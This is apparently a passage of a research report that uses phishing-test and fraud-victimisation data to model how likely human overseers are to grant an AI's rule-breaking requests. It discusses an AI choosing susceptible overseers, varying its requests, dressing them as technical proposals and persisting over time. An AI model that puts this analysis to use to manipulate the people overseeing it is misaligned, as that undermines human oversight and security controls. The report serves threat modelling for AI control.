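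The effect of an earlier click also depended on how similar the next email was. The researchers recorded which of five persuasive features each email used: authority, urgency, a financial appeal, curiosity and a reference to something internal to the university. An earlier click raised the chance of another by 4.1 points when the two emails had no features in common, and by 11.1 points when their features were identical. A person who has fallen for an urgent message from a manager is therefore a better target for another such message than for one offering a free gift.

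At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, half the staff saw a training page after falling for a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked at least twice, compared with 647 in the half without training. The page may have given people false confidence that the company was protecting them. But training can't be the main source of repeat clicking, because if everyone in the untrained half had been equally likely to click, only about 460 of them would have clicked at least twice.

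Selecting people who failed earlier tests and tracking how they respond to new emails gives more direct evidence of a lasting difference. *Evaluation of a mandatory phishing training program for high-risk employees* reports such a study at a US healthcare system, where everyone in the high-risk group had clicked on at least five simulated phishing emails. The employer required them to take a training course, which had no substantial effect on their click rate. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, the group kept failing more often than other employees in the next five tests. This difference remained even though some people must have been in the group through bad luck, which would have lowered its later failure rate.

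### What repeat clickers have in common

Canham, Fiore and colleagues (2019) argued early on, in *The enduring mystery of the repeat Clickers*, that a persistent minority repeatedly clicks on phishing emails because of personal traits, either alone or combined with the situation. There is still little evidence about which traits are responsible.

For *Repeat clicking* (2023), Canham interviewed three repeat clickers and three employees who never failed a test and regularly reported suspicious emails. Both groups could describe the warning signs of a phishing email. The repeat clickers were more confident that they could spot one and had more rigid habits for checking their email. They also forgot an identifier that Canham had told them they would need to remember. Six interviews can only suggest explanations, but the repeat clickers didn't seem to lack knowledge. If that is generally true,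 a quiz about security rules would not identify the most susceptible overseers.

A later study, *Not All Victims Are Created Equal* (2024), compared repeat clickers with other people at a university. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs found that repeat clickers spent less time working online but checked their email more often. They also tended to enjoy effortful thinking less, and were more likely to believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Each participant received only four phishing emails over four weeks, so many of the repeat clickers may have been unlucky. The emails were sent shortly after the university had stopped in-person classes because of COVID-19.

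Information that employers already hold is not much more helpful for predicting who will click. Lain and colleagues found that employees aged 18 and 19 clicked the most of any age group. People who use a single specialised program all day, such as branch staff, clicked more than both office workers and people who rarely use a computer at work. Gender made no difference once they took job type into account. Yet the paper's statistics imply that age and type of computer use each explained less than 0.2% of the variation in how often people clicked. Much of that variation was chance, but the two characteristics together explain only about 1% of the part that came from differences between people.

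Susceptibility can also be temporary. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees for a year at 20 European companies with the same owner. During the months when many people joined, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of those who fell for a phishing email, making them roughly three times as likely to fall for one as their colleagues. New employees don't yet know what an ordinary message from the company looks like, but presumably they learn.

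Tóth and colleagues believe their mandatory training also helped. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% at the end of the year, and they report that people who completed the training after a failure were about 70% less likely to fail again. But the study had no control group, and most people who fail once won't fail again even if they learn nothing. Employees received up to ten emails each, and 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If everyone had the same 5.1% chance of failing each time and training had no effect, 78% of the people who failed at all would have failed only once. The actual figure was about 65%, so there were more repeat clickers than chance would produce, though training may still have worked.

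### The message and the job

The differences between emails are at least as striking as those between people. Tóth and colleagues used 31 templates, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. The most successful was a personalised notification that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a program for tracking software work. It went to only two of the 30 groups of employees, so the 36% could be partly due to who was in them. Among templates that went to at least 20 groups, success rates still varied sixfold, from 1.8% to 10.8%.

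The range was similarly wide at UC San Diego Health, where 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy. Failure rates had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across emails and, based on the fitted curve, about 8 points across people, so the message mattered about as much as the person. Training reduced the failure rate by 1.7 points on average.

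Some of this variation depends on how convincing the email is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is to recognise. Rozema (2025) reports that click rates rose from 7.0% to 15.0% as the emails became harder to recognise, and the university study by Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs also found that the scale's scores corresponded closely to click rates. Language models can write convincing messages for almost any recipient, so an AI would probably not be limited to emails that are easy to recognise as phishing.

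The same email can convince one employee and look absurd to another. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) reports on phishing exercises in a unit of about 70 people at NIST. Click rates in the first 12 exercises, held over three and a half years, ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%, and nobody could explain why. The researchers therefore ran three more and asked people afterwards why they had or had not clicked.

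Of 73 people, 15 (20.5%) fell for an email about an unpaid invoice. The rate was 11.6% for a voicemail notification and 9.1% for an order confirmation. With so few people, the differences between these rates could be due to chance, but the employees' explanations help show why some fell for the invoice and others didn't. Many of those who opened it paid suppliers or managed contracts for their job. One had spoken to a new employee in accounts payable the day before and assumed the email came from that person. Employees with no purchasing authority wondered why anybody would send them an invoice, and several looked up the supposed sender in the staff directory and found no such person.

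Greene and colleagues also found that employees who didn't click were concerned about malware. Those who clicked were often trying to do their jobs well and worried about what would happen if they ignored the message, such as a supplier going unpaid or a supervisor waiting for an answer.

The number of repeat clickers can hide large differences in how likely employees are to fall for a particular email. Suppose that a company sends ten emails, each suited to the work of a different tenth of its staff. Everyone has a 50% chance of clicking on the email that suits their own job and a 2% chance of clicking on each of the others, so each email catches 6.8% of the staff on average. If everyone had a 6.8% chance with every email, 14.5% of them would click at least twice. In this company only 9% would. Someone who looked only at repeat clickers would conclude that the employees were remarkably alike,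 even though a tenth of them had a 50% chance of falling for each email and the rest had a 2% chance.

The fitted curves therefore describe only the differences between people that persist from one email to the next. People could differ considerably more in how susceptible they are to any one request, and the most susceptible people could change from request to request. If an AI is trying to get access to a database, the most susceptible overseer may be an engineer who approves dozens of access requests a week and worries about holding up colleagues. That engineer may never have failed a phishing test about parcels or vacation days.

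## What research on fraud victims says about who complies

Fraud data are harder to interpret than phishing tests, in which the employer decides how many messages each person receives. Fraudsters contact some people far more often than others, so someone who loses money may be unusually easy to persuade or may just have been contacted more often. But fraud data record decisions that cost people real money, and some records follow the same victims for years.

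### Exposure and compliance

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization*, distinguish encountering fraud from losing money to it. They used a 2015 survey that asked 36,202 Chinese households whether they had encountered consumer fraud in the past year and, if so, whether they had lost money. Fraudsters had reached 21,221 households (58.6%), and 1,284 of those (6.05%) had lost money, which is about 3.5% of all households surveyed.

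The 6.05% covers a year of attempts, so any household that faced several must have had a lower chance of complying with each one. If each of these households had faced ten independent attempts, about a 0.6% chance of losing money on each attempt would produce the 6.05%. Xu and colleagues don't report how many attempts there were.

Different traits also predicted each of the two steps. Households with more assets, income and spending were more likely to encounter fraud, but once they had encountered it, wealth made no significant difference to whether they lost money. Younger people encountered more fraud, but among people who encountered it, those who lost money were slightly older on average than those who didn't. A survey that covered only losses could easily have made wealthy households seem easier to deceive, when fraudsters may just find them more attractive targets.

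Xu and colleagues also used 150 facts about each household to train one model to predict who would encounter fraud and another to predict who would lose money. The second was barely better than guessing. Given one household that lost money and one that encountered fraud without losing any, it assigned the higher risk to the household that lost money 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure for predicting encounters was 67.5%. The facts included income, debts, education and attitudes to risk, which is more than most employers know about their staff.

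### Why the published rates differ

Other surveys give very different rates. AARP, an American organisation for older people, commissioned a survey of more than 9,000 adults of all ages. Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022), in *A Moment's Notice*, report that 15% of them had lost money to a scam in the past year. In Japan, Kadoya, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is Next?*, found that 4.97% of 11,218 adults had experienced fraud in the past three years. The surveys counted different things, so the roughly ninefold difference in yearly rates does not show that Americans are nine times as likely as Japanese people to fall for a scam.

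| Survey | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese households | One year | Lost money to any consumer fraud | 3.5% |
| American adults | One year | Lost money to any of 26 scams | 15% |
| Japanese adults | Three years | Experienced any of three frauds, with or without a loss | 4.97% |

The Japanese survey covered false bills, fake loan guarantees and fake refunds. It left out fraud in which a caller pretends to be the victim's child or grandchild and asks for money, a type that Kadoya and colleagues believe is probably more common than others. The 4.97% also includes people who spotted the fraud in time, so it doesn't measure compliance alone. The Chinese figure is for households, and the one person who answered for each household may not have known about every relative's losses.

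The wording of the question probably matters too, because a list of 26 named scams reminds people of incidents they would otherwise forget. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks only whether a person has been a victim of fraud in the past five years. In 2022, 10.2% said yes, according to Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*. That is lower than AARP's one-year rate, though AARP's respondents also included younger adults. The rate among the older group was 5.0% in 2008, and it may have doubled because people became easier to deceive or, just as easily, because fraudsters made more attempts.

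### What victims leave out

All these rates depend on people knowing they were defrauded and being willing to say so. Police figures miss even more victims. In *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults*, the National Institute of Justice gives this as a reason for running a national survey that includes victims who never went to the police.

Researchers can occasionally check what victims say against other evidence. The US Postal Inspection Service intercepts envelopes addressed to mail fraudsters, and the return addresses show which households have just tried to pay. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) sent a survey to 4,081 of these households and analysed 823 replies from people aged 60 or over. About 36% of these respondents reported no fraud in the past year.

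The share of victims who hide or forget what happened may be smaller than a third. Inspectors had identified most of the addresses between July 2021 and January 2023, and the survey ended in October 2023, so some of the payments were more than a year old. The researchers also had no names, so a husband may have answered truthfully about himself when his wife had sent the money.

If the people who fall for fraud most often are also the least likely to recognise it, even moderate under-reporting could lead a survey to underestimate the number of highly susceptible people by more than it underestimates average susceptibility.

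### People who pay again and again

Fraudsters' own records don't rely on victims' self-reports. American postal inspectors seized the customer databases of four mail scams that operated between 1999 and 2018. Some sold psychic readings, and others promised sweepstakes or lottery prizes. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, linked the databases and found 11.9 million payments from 1,383,755 people.

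| Payments made | Share of victims | Share of the money | Average loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38% | 3% | $22 |
| 2 to 20 | 53% | 35% | about $160 |
| More than 20 | 9% | 62% | $1,771 |

The researchers call people who paid more than 20 times "chronic victims". These victims paid 59 times on average and made about 60% of all the payments. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) reports that the 10,000 most frequent victims each responded between 82 and 562 times.

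Chronic victims are a small part of the population. The Postal Inspection Service estimates that 3% of American adults have ever mailed money to a scam of this kind. If 9% of them become chronic victims, as in the four databases, that is about one adult in 370.

Chance can't explain such uneven numbers. The average victim paid about nine times, and if everyone had been equally likely to pay at any moment, only about 0.02% of victims would have paid more than 20 times. But the unevenness doesn't measure susceptibility, because fraudsters trade the names of people who have paid, so each payment brings more letters. The National Institute of Justice (2025) cautions in *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* that the databases record payments but not the letters people ignored. Someone who paid 60 times may have received 100 letters or several thousand, which would imply very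 different probabilities of compliance.

The timing of the payments is just as hard to interpret. On average, 201 days passed between a victim's first and second payments, but only 20 days between payments after the twentieth. Victims may have become easier to persuade, or fraudsters may have written to them more often. The average gap would also have shortened somewhat even if neither victims nor fraudsters had changed their behavior, because people who pay once a year count towards the early gaps but rarely reach a twentieth payment.

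The concentration of losses is partly a feature of cheap scams, in which a typical payment was $20 to $40. *Financial frauds’ victim profiles in developing countries* distinguishes a small number of chronic victims, who repeatedly lose modest sums, from a larger number who lose a large sum once or a few times. A breach is more like the second kind of loss, because an overseer who has never broken a rule can do serious damage by breaking one once.

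### What predicts repeat victimisation

Researchers have studied age more thoroughly than any other characteristic, but it is a weak predictor of who complies. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) uses the same seized databases, which cover almost 20 years. Victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their 50s, and victims aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. These differences are small compared with the gap between people who paid once and people who paid 59 times, and they may partly reflect how much fraudulent mail each age group received.

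DeLiema and colleagues found larger differences when they asked known victims about their lives. Each extra point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with about 46% more incidents of fraud in the past year. People who had recently bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards reported about 50% more incidents than people who had bought neither, and those who would struggle to find $2,000 in an emergency reported about 30% more. Age, education and income made no clear difference among these older victims. The researchers had expected living with other people, seeing friends and family often, and asking trusted people for advice about money to help, but these made no clear difference either.

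Some of these predictors probably work by exposing people to more fraud attempts. DeLiema and colleagues also found more fraud among people who answer calls from unknown numbers and enter sweepstakes, which gives fraudsters more opportunities whether or not the person is easy to persuade. Loneliness seems more likely to affect compliance, because a lonely person may welcome a friendly letter that others would throw away. All the predictors together accounted for 23% of the variation in the number of incidents people reported.

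### Evidence that susceptibility lasts

Researchers explain these differences in two main ways. One is that susceptibility is a lasting trait, so the people who are easiest to persuade this year will mostly be the easiest next year too. The other is that it is a temporary state that almost anyone can enter after a bereavement, a divorce or a bad month at work.

Suppose 5% of an organisation's overseers are highly susceptible in any given month. If they are always the same people, the organisation could in principle identify them and change what they are allowed to approve. If a random 5% are susceptible each month, about 46% of overseers will be susceptible at least once in a year, and a list of last year's susceptible people won't help predict who will be susceptible next. An AI that approached everybody once would have the same chance of success in either case.

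Much of the evidence that susceptibility to fraud is a trait comes from questionnaires people completed after a fraud. Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues (2022), in *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, compared 56 victims with 99 non-victims. Victims scored higher on a nine-item scale that covers, for example, whether people pick up the phone as soon as it rings and whether they are confident that nobody could scam them. But losing their savings to a caller may well change how people describe themselves, and the researchers only partly solved this problem by asking victims to recall their earlier attitudes.

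Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, showed 701 Americans a scam letter announcing a $500,000 prize and asked how likely they were to call a number to claim it. Overall, 43% were willing to call, although only 25% thought the letter was genuine. People who had fallen for scams before and people who rated themselves as susceptible were more willing to call. Willingness did not differ significantly between participants told to concentrate on the letter's exact details and those told to imagine summarising it for a friend.

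That fits the trait account, but a short reading instruction is a weak test of whether circumstances matter. The 43% is also a poor estimate of how many people would comply in real life. Among the 369 participants who remembered receiving a similar offer outside the experiment, 14% said they had responded.

Leguizamon and colleagues ran a better test because they measured vulnerability first and then counted the frauds that followed. In 2018, some participants in the Health and Retirement Study answered six questions about how they saw their own finances. After excluding people defrauded before 2018, the researchers had usable answers from 304 participants. By 2022, 2 of the 103 people with low vulnerability scores had been defrauded, compared with 5 of the 105 with middling scores and 12 of the 96 with high scores.

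A few questions asked up to four years earlier identified a group that contained 12 of the 19 victims, which is impressive for so short a questionnaire, but the group also included 84 people who reported no fraud. Nineteen victims are also too few for a precise estimate. The score may have predicted exposure rather than compliance, since Leguizamon and colleagues didn't know how often anyone had encountered fraud.

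The mail fraud data suggest that the risk can persist for years. About 70% of the 2,857 addresses that inspectors supplied for a later experiment were already in the databases seized from the four scams, the last of which had stopped operating in 2018. Langton and colleagues monitored a control group for four months. Of the 570 control addresses in the old databases, 31.6% sent money to a scam again, compared with 8.9% of the 90 that inspectors had caught only once and that weren't in them.

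This is strong evidence of lasting differences in risk, but weaker evidence of lasting differences in how likely people are to comply with a given request. An address that was on fraudsters' lists in 2015 may still be on them, and its occupants may pay more often because they get more letters. Phishing tests are better evidence about compliance because persistent differences appeared among employees who received similar numbers of emails.

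### Evidence that susceptibility passes

AARP's survey is the most direct evidence for the second account. Victims had experienced an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 among people who hadn't lost money. They also reported stronger emotions during their encounters with fraudsters and less support from their families. Stress could plausibly make people easier to persuade by leaving them less time and attention to check a story.

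The survey also found that victims had encountered 58% more frauds than other people. Differences in exposure could produce a gap of that size even if everybody were equally susceptible. Suppose half of all adults face two attempts a year, the other half face ten, and each attempt has a 2.8% chance of succeeding, whoever the target is. About 15% of people would then lose money in a year, which matches AARP's rate, and the victims would have faced 54% more attempts than everyone else.

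This doesn't explain why victims had twice as many stressful events, unless stressful events also bring people into contact with more fraudsters. They might, because someone who is looking for a job, selling a house or dating again after a divorce has to deal with many strangers.

Some of the stress may also have resulted from the fraud. The review *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* describes lower well-being, social withdrawal and loss of trust among victims afterwards. A person who loses money and then falls out with a spouse over it will report more stress and less family support, even if life was calm before the fraud.

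AARP's comparison is also weak because it compares different people at one moment. If some people's lives are stressful for decades, their susceptibility would look like a trait to anyone who followed them over that time. A proper test of the second account would check whether the same person is easier to persuade in a bad month than in a good one.

Langton and colleagues' experiment shows that susceptibility can change. Inspectors returned intercepted payments to households in the control group without explanation. Other households, chosen at random, received a letter explaining the scam and, over the following weeks, several further mailings encouraging them to become "fraud fighters". Over the monitoring period, 28.6% of the control group paid a scam again, compared with 23.5% of the households that received the full set of mailings.

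Because the mailings were randomly assigned, unequal targeting is unlikely to explain this difference. The counts imply an 18% reduction, and Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, put the reduction in risk at 22%. The benefit may not last once the mailings stop, because they were still arriving during part of the monitoring period. Of the long-term victims who received them, 25.6% still sent money again. Their susceptibility could be reduced, but about five mailings removed only a small part of it.

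As with phishing clicks, falling for one fraud may itself raise the risk of falling for another, which criminologists call state dependence. In *It Happened Again*, Snyder and Golladay used a national survey to compare people who had experienced one financial fraud with those who had experienced several. They found some support for state dependence and less for lasting differences between people as the explanation. Their result is consistent with the trade in victims' names, which would increase a person's risk without changing how easy they are to persuade.

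### Different scams find different people

Both accounts describe how easy a person is to persuade in general, but fraud victims, like employees in phishing tests, also differ in which requests persuade them. In the seized databases, only 10% of victims had paid both a psychic scam and a sweepstakes scam. The counts Kadoya and colleagues published for Japan imply that, of the 558 people who had experienced fraud, only 43 had experienced more than one of the three types.

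These overlaps are small but much larger than chance would produce. If falling for a psychic scam and falling for a sweepstakes scam were independent, at most about 2,300 of 250 million American adults would have paid both kinds, but about 138,000 did. In the Japanese survey, 43 people were victims of more than one type of fraud, compared with about 9 expected by chance. So something general makes certain people more likely to be victims, whether that is their character, their circumstances or their presence on fraudsters' lists. Still, most victims appear under only one kind of scam.

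Different scams also tend to have different victims. In Japan, older people with more savings but lower incomes were more likely to experience refund fraud, in which a caller talks the victim through a bank transfer that supposedly returns money to them. People who worried less about old age were more likely to experience loan guarantee fraud. Loneliness and careless spending were associated with refund fraud, loan guarantee fraud and false billing, while poor financial knowledge was associated only with the last two.

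More education can go with a higher risk of one type of fraud and a lower risk of another. Kadoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which victims of investment fraud tended to be well educated and financially literate, while victims of lottery fraud tended to be neither. DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018) found no single characteristic that reliably predicted fraud in all three of their survey samples, but when they combined the samples, better-educated people reported more fraud. Better-educated people may just be more willing to report fraud, and fraudsters have little reason to offer investments to people without savings. But people who know about finance may also enjoy assessing investments and trust their own judgement of them, which could make an investment offer more tempting but not a lottery letter.

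In *When awareness is not enough*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 765 Chinese students a questionnaire that measures five parts of susceptibility to online fraud: desire for money, reliance on quick judgements, appetite for financial risk, lack of knowledge about fraud, and openness to social influence. They sorted the students by their answers and found groups with low, moderate and high susceptibility. A single general trait could have produced the same three groups, so the result doesn't show how separate the five parts are.

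An AI would probably support its request to an overseer with technical reasons and documents, and appeal to the person's expertise, so the request would look more like an investment proposal than a lottery scam. The overseer most likely to grant it could be a confident senior engineer who would never fall for a psychic scam.

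## What repeated attempts on the same person add

An AI agent that works with the same engineer every day has many chances to ask for something the rules forbid. The mail fraudsters who wrote to the same households for years evidently found persistence worthwhile. How much persistence adds depends on how widely people differ in susceptibility, and on whether someone who has refused once becomes easier or harder to persuade.

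### Many attempts on one overseer

Suppose an AI makes k attempts on one overseer, whose compliance probability is p every time and whose earlier answers don't affect later ones. The earlier formula for n overseers then applies, with k in place of n:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attempt on any overseer has a 1% chance of succeeding, a hundred attempts on one person and one attempt on each of a hundred people both have a 63% chance of causing at least one breach.

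If overseers differ and the AI picks one at random, its chance of success is the average over everyone it might have picked. Writing E for that average gives

chance of at least one breach = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

The result can be far lower. In the imaginary organisation where 98 overseers always refuse and two comply half the time, the average p is also 1%. But a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen person would have only a 2% chance of success, because there is a 98% chance that the person chosen always refuses.

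If the average chance of complying with a single request stays the same, differences between people can only lower the chance that repeated attempts on a random person succeed. For example, if two overseers each have a 10% chance of complying with any one request, each has an 88% chance of having complied at least once after 20 attempts. If one instead has a 15% chance per request and the other 5%, the more susceptible overseer's 88% rises only eight points, to 96%, because that person was already likely to comply at least once. The other's falls 24 points, to 64%, so the average drops to 80%.

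When an AI makes repeated attempts on the same person, each extra point of compliance probability adds less to the chance of an eventual breach than the point before it. By Jensen's inequality, the AI's gains from susceptible people therefore never make up for its losses on resistant ones, compared with a population in which everyone has the average probability. This makes no difference for a single attempt. With two attempts, the loss is exactly the variance of the compliance probability, which is usually tiny, and it becomes large only after many attempts.

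The expected number of breaches is k times the average p, however much p varies between people. When p varies a lot, more of those breaches are repeat breaches by the same people.

### Fifty phishing emails

The phishing data indicate a realistic size for this effect. The table uses the beta distribution fitted to the company that Lain and colleagues studied, where employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. It also includes the simpler model that matched the company's counts about as well, in which a fifth of the staff have a 16.8% chance of clicking on each email and everyone else has a 2.9% chance.

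| Emails sent to each person | Clicked at least once, everyone alike | Beta distribution | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| 20 | 69% | 54% | 55% |
| 50 | 95% | 74% | 82% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 84% | 96% |

After 50 emails, about 74% of employees would have clicked at least once according to the beta distribution, compared with 95% if all employees were equally likely to click. Employees would have clicked 2.8 times on average in either case.

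The 74% is a long extrapolation, since nobody at the company received more than eight emails. The beta distribution and the two-group version give almost identical results up to 20 emails and then diverge, because they make different assumptions about the most careful employees. The beta distribution gives about 17% of the staff a compliance probability below 1%, and most of those people would ignore all 50 emails. In the two-group version, nobody is below 2.9%. Eight emails per person are too few to distinguish someone who clicks on one in 50 from someone who clicks on one in 500.

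Lain and colleagues conclude that many employees will eventually fall for phishing if the emails keep coming. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but it depends on how many people would never click. If 44% of the staff would never click and everyone else had a 10.2% chance each time, the average and the 32% would both still match the results, and no number of emails would catch more than 56% of the company. That version predicts about 1,580 repeat clickers, but the company recorded 1,448, so it fits worse than the other two. Still, many overseers might never grant a request that plainly breaks a security rule, and persistence would then help much less than the phishing figures suggest.

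The fitted curve also shows that the success rate can fall without anyone growing more careful, because the people most likely to click tend to do so early. A randomly chosen employee has a 5.7% chance of clicking on the first email. Among employees who have ignored eight emails, the chance of clicking on the next email is 3.8%, and among those who have ignored 49 it is 1.4%, even though each individual's chance stays the same.

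### Asking again or asking for something else

The formulas treat each attempt as independent of the others, which is doubtful if the AI keeps making the same request. An overseer who refused access to a database because an audit was under way will probably refuse again tomorrow for the same reason.

The earlier example of ten emails shows how much variety could matter. Each employee had a 50% chance of clicking the one email that suited their job and a 2% chance of clicking each of the others. If a randomly chosen employee receives the same email ten times, the chance of at least one click is 26%, because the email usually suits somebody else's job. If the employee receives each of the ten emails once, the chance is 58%.

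That is higher than the 51% expected if every person had the average 6.8% chance with every email. Differences between people make repeated attempts less effective, but varying the requests can make them more effective, because the AI will eventually try the one that suits the person. Phishing tests suggest that the message matters about as much as the person, so an AI that tries ten different approaches is probably more dangerous than one that repeats the same approach ten times.

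### Whether people become harder to persuade

The best evidence on whether p stays constant comes from a quiz in which participants earned money for correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 354 people answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned Claude to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Another 354 people faced human persuaders, who earned bonuses for succeeding.

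Claude's persuasiveness began about 13 points above the human persuaders' and fell by about one point with each question, while theirs stayed constant. Everybody answered all ten questions, including the people who had already followed Claude's advice, so the decline can't have come from susceptible people dropping out of the count. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3's persuasiveness declined at a similar rate.

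Most of the decline came from bad advice. Compliance fell by 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for a wrong answer, while the fall when it argued for the right one was small enough to be due to chance. After a participant had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, compliance with Claude's later advice was 60.5% instead of 72.6%. Knowledgeable people are more likely to notice bad advice and less likely to need advice at all, which could explain part of that gap. But this should have produced a similar gap for human persuaders, and their gap was less than one point. Liu, Salvi and colleagues reasonably conclude that participants learned to discount the AI's advice after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer.

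The quiz measured actions, though easy ones. People chose an answer and lost money if it was wrong, but they broke no rule. Each question was new, so the quiz shows what happens when an AI makes a series of different requests, not when it keeps pressing the same one.

A modest decline in p can matter as much as the differences between people. Participants followed Claude's wrong advice 45.7% of the time on average, so a fall of 1.6 points is a relative decline of about 3.5%. If every employee in the phishing example started with the same 5.67% chance of clicking, and that chance shrank by 3.5% after each email, 75% would have clicked at least once after 50 emails, compared with 95% if the chance stayed constant. Even with unlimited emails, only 81% would ever click. Applying a rate from a quiz to phishing is speculative, but the calculation shows that the constant-p formula could seriously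 overstate the effect of repeated attempts.

The quiz also provides rare evidence of how much people differ in their responses to an AI. A typical participant received wrong advice on about five questions, and the share of it that people followed had a standard deviation of 31.7 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to follow it, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 24 points. After removing the variation due to chance, which is slightly smaller when people differ, the standard deviation of people's underlying probabilities of following wrong advice was also about 24 points. The correlation between one person's responses to any two pieces of wrong advice was about 0.23, compared with about 0.06 for phishing emails. Some of this variation reflects knowledge rather than susceptibility, because people who don't know the answer have little reason to resist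 wrong advice, and an overseer who can't check an AI's technical claims is in much the same position.

People may become more resistant to repeated attempts because they grow suspicious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Some participants first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. The chatbot was less persuasive with these participants by at least two points on every issue, while a simpler label made little difference. An overseer who has recognised several earlier attempts has worked out some of what the card disclosed. But the card told participants the chatbot's aim directly, whereas an overseer may never discover the aim of an AI that keeps its requests plausible.

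Opinions can also settle within a single conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people arguing with a language model changed their stance less often as the discussion went on, and only occasionally after about 20 turns. This is weaker evidence of growing resistance than the quiz, because the people who were ready to move may already have moved. But it suggests that a long conversation isn't equivalent to many separate attempts.

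### How long the effect of a conversation lasts

If each conversation made an overseer permanently a little more willing to break a rule, an AI could succeed just by continuing to try. Most of the evidence on whether this happens is about opinions rather than willingness to break rules.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI had originally raised these people's agreement with a policy by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that more of the effect lasts over a shorter period, with between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remaining after a month.

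No experiment described here repeated the conversation every month, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If each monthly conversation moves someone by the same amount and 40% of any shift survives each month, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. Shifts seem to fade more slowly after the first month, though. At a steady 40%, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh remained. If retention follows a smooth curve between the two measurements, the total shift after the tenth monthly conversation would be about three times the effect of one.

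The estimate of three times is probably too high. The two measurements come from different experiments with different models, and people who already mostly agree can't shift as far. A person who has heard the same case nine times may also be bored by it. But the calculation shows that a large drop after ten months doesn't rule out gradual accumulation in someone who talks to an AI every week.

In the only long experiment among these studies, repeated persuasion had very little cumulative effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, it moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary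 chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 21 points.

This is good evidence that long contact with a persuasive AI doesn't automatically change minds. The effect of each attempt is harder to estimate, because the result depends on both how often people mentioned the policy and how they reacted when the chatbot argued back. The effects of some early arguments may also have faded before the eight weeks ended.

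Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is convincing for voters, who can talk about something else, but less so for overseers, whose job may include reading an AI's requests and its reasons for them. An AI agent that needs more access has an ordinary reason to bring it up every day.

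Everyday contact with an AI is also different from a series of persuasion attempts. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 1,523 Americans consider four policy topics, with at most one three-minute AI conversation on each. Models instructed to argue for one side moved people's stated positions about 10.6 points more than models that discussed the topic naturally, and the natural discussions had no detectable effect. An engineer who has exchanged a thousand routine messages with an AI may therefore have faced no persuasion attempts. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that small shifts could build up through repeated use, but they treat this as an open question, and their experiment measured each position straight after the conversation.

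One study, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), reports that manipulation compounds. In it, 120 people did twelve tasks with manipulative and neutral AI responses, and were followed up a day and a week later. After three or more manipulative exchanges, people returned to their earlier behaviour 28% more slowly. The finding is a weak basis for any estimate because the sample is small, the outcome measures combine behaviour with trust and emotion, and the paper gives two different values, 0.71 and 0.90, for the same correlation.

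The opinion results do not directly show how an overseer's willingness to act would change. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. An overseer's opinion of an AI could therefore return to where it started while the overseer became quicker to approve the AI's requests, or the reverse could happen.

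### When one yes leads to another

Phishing tests, which record people's actions, suggest that people are more susceptible after an attempt succeeds. Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking on one phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. People who have complied once may therefore become easier to persuade, even if people who have refused become harder to persuade.

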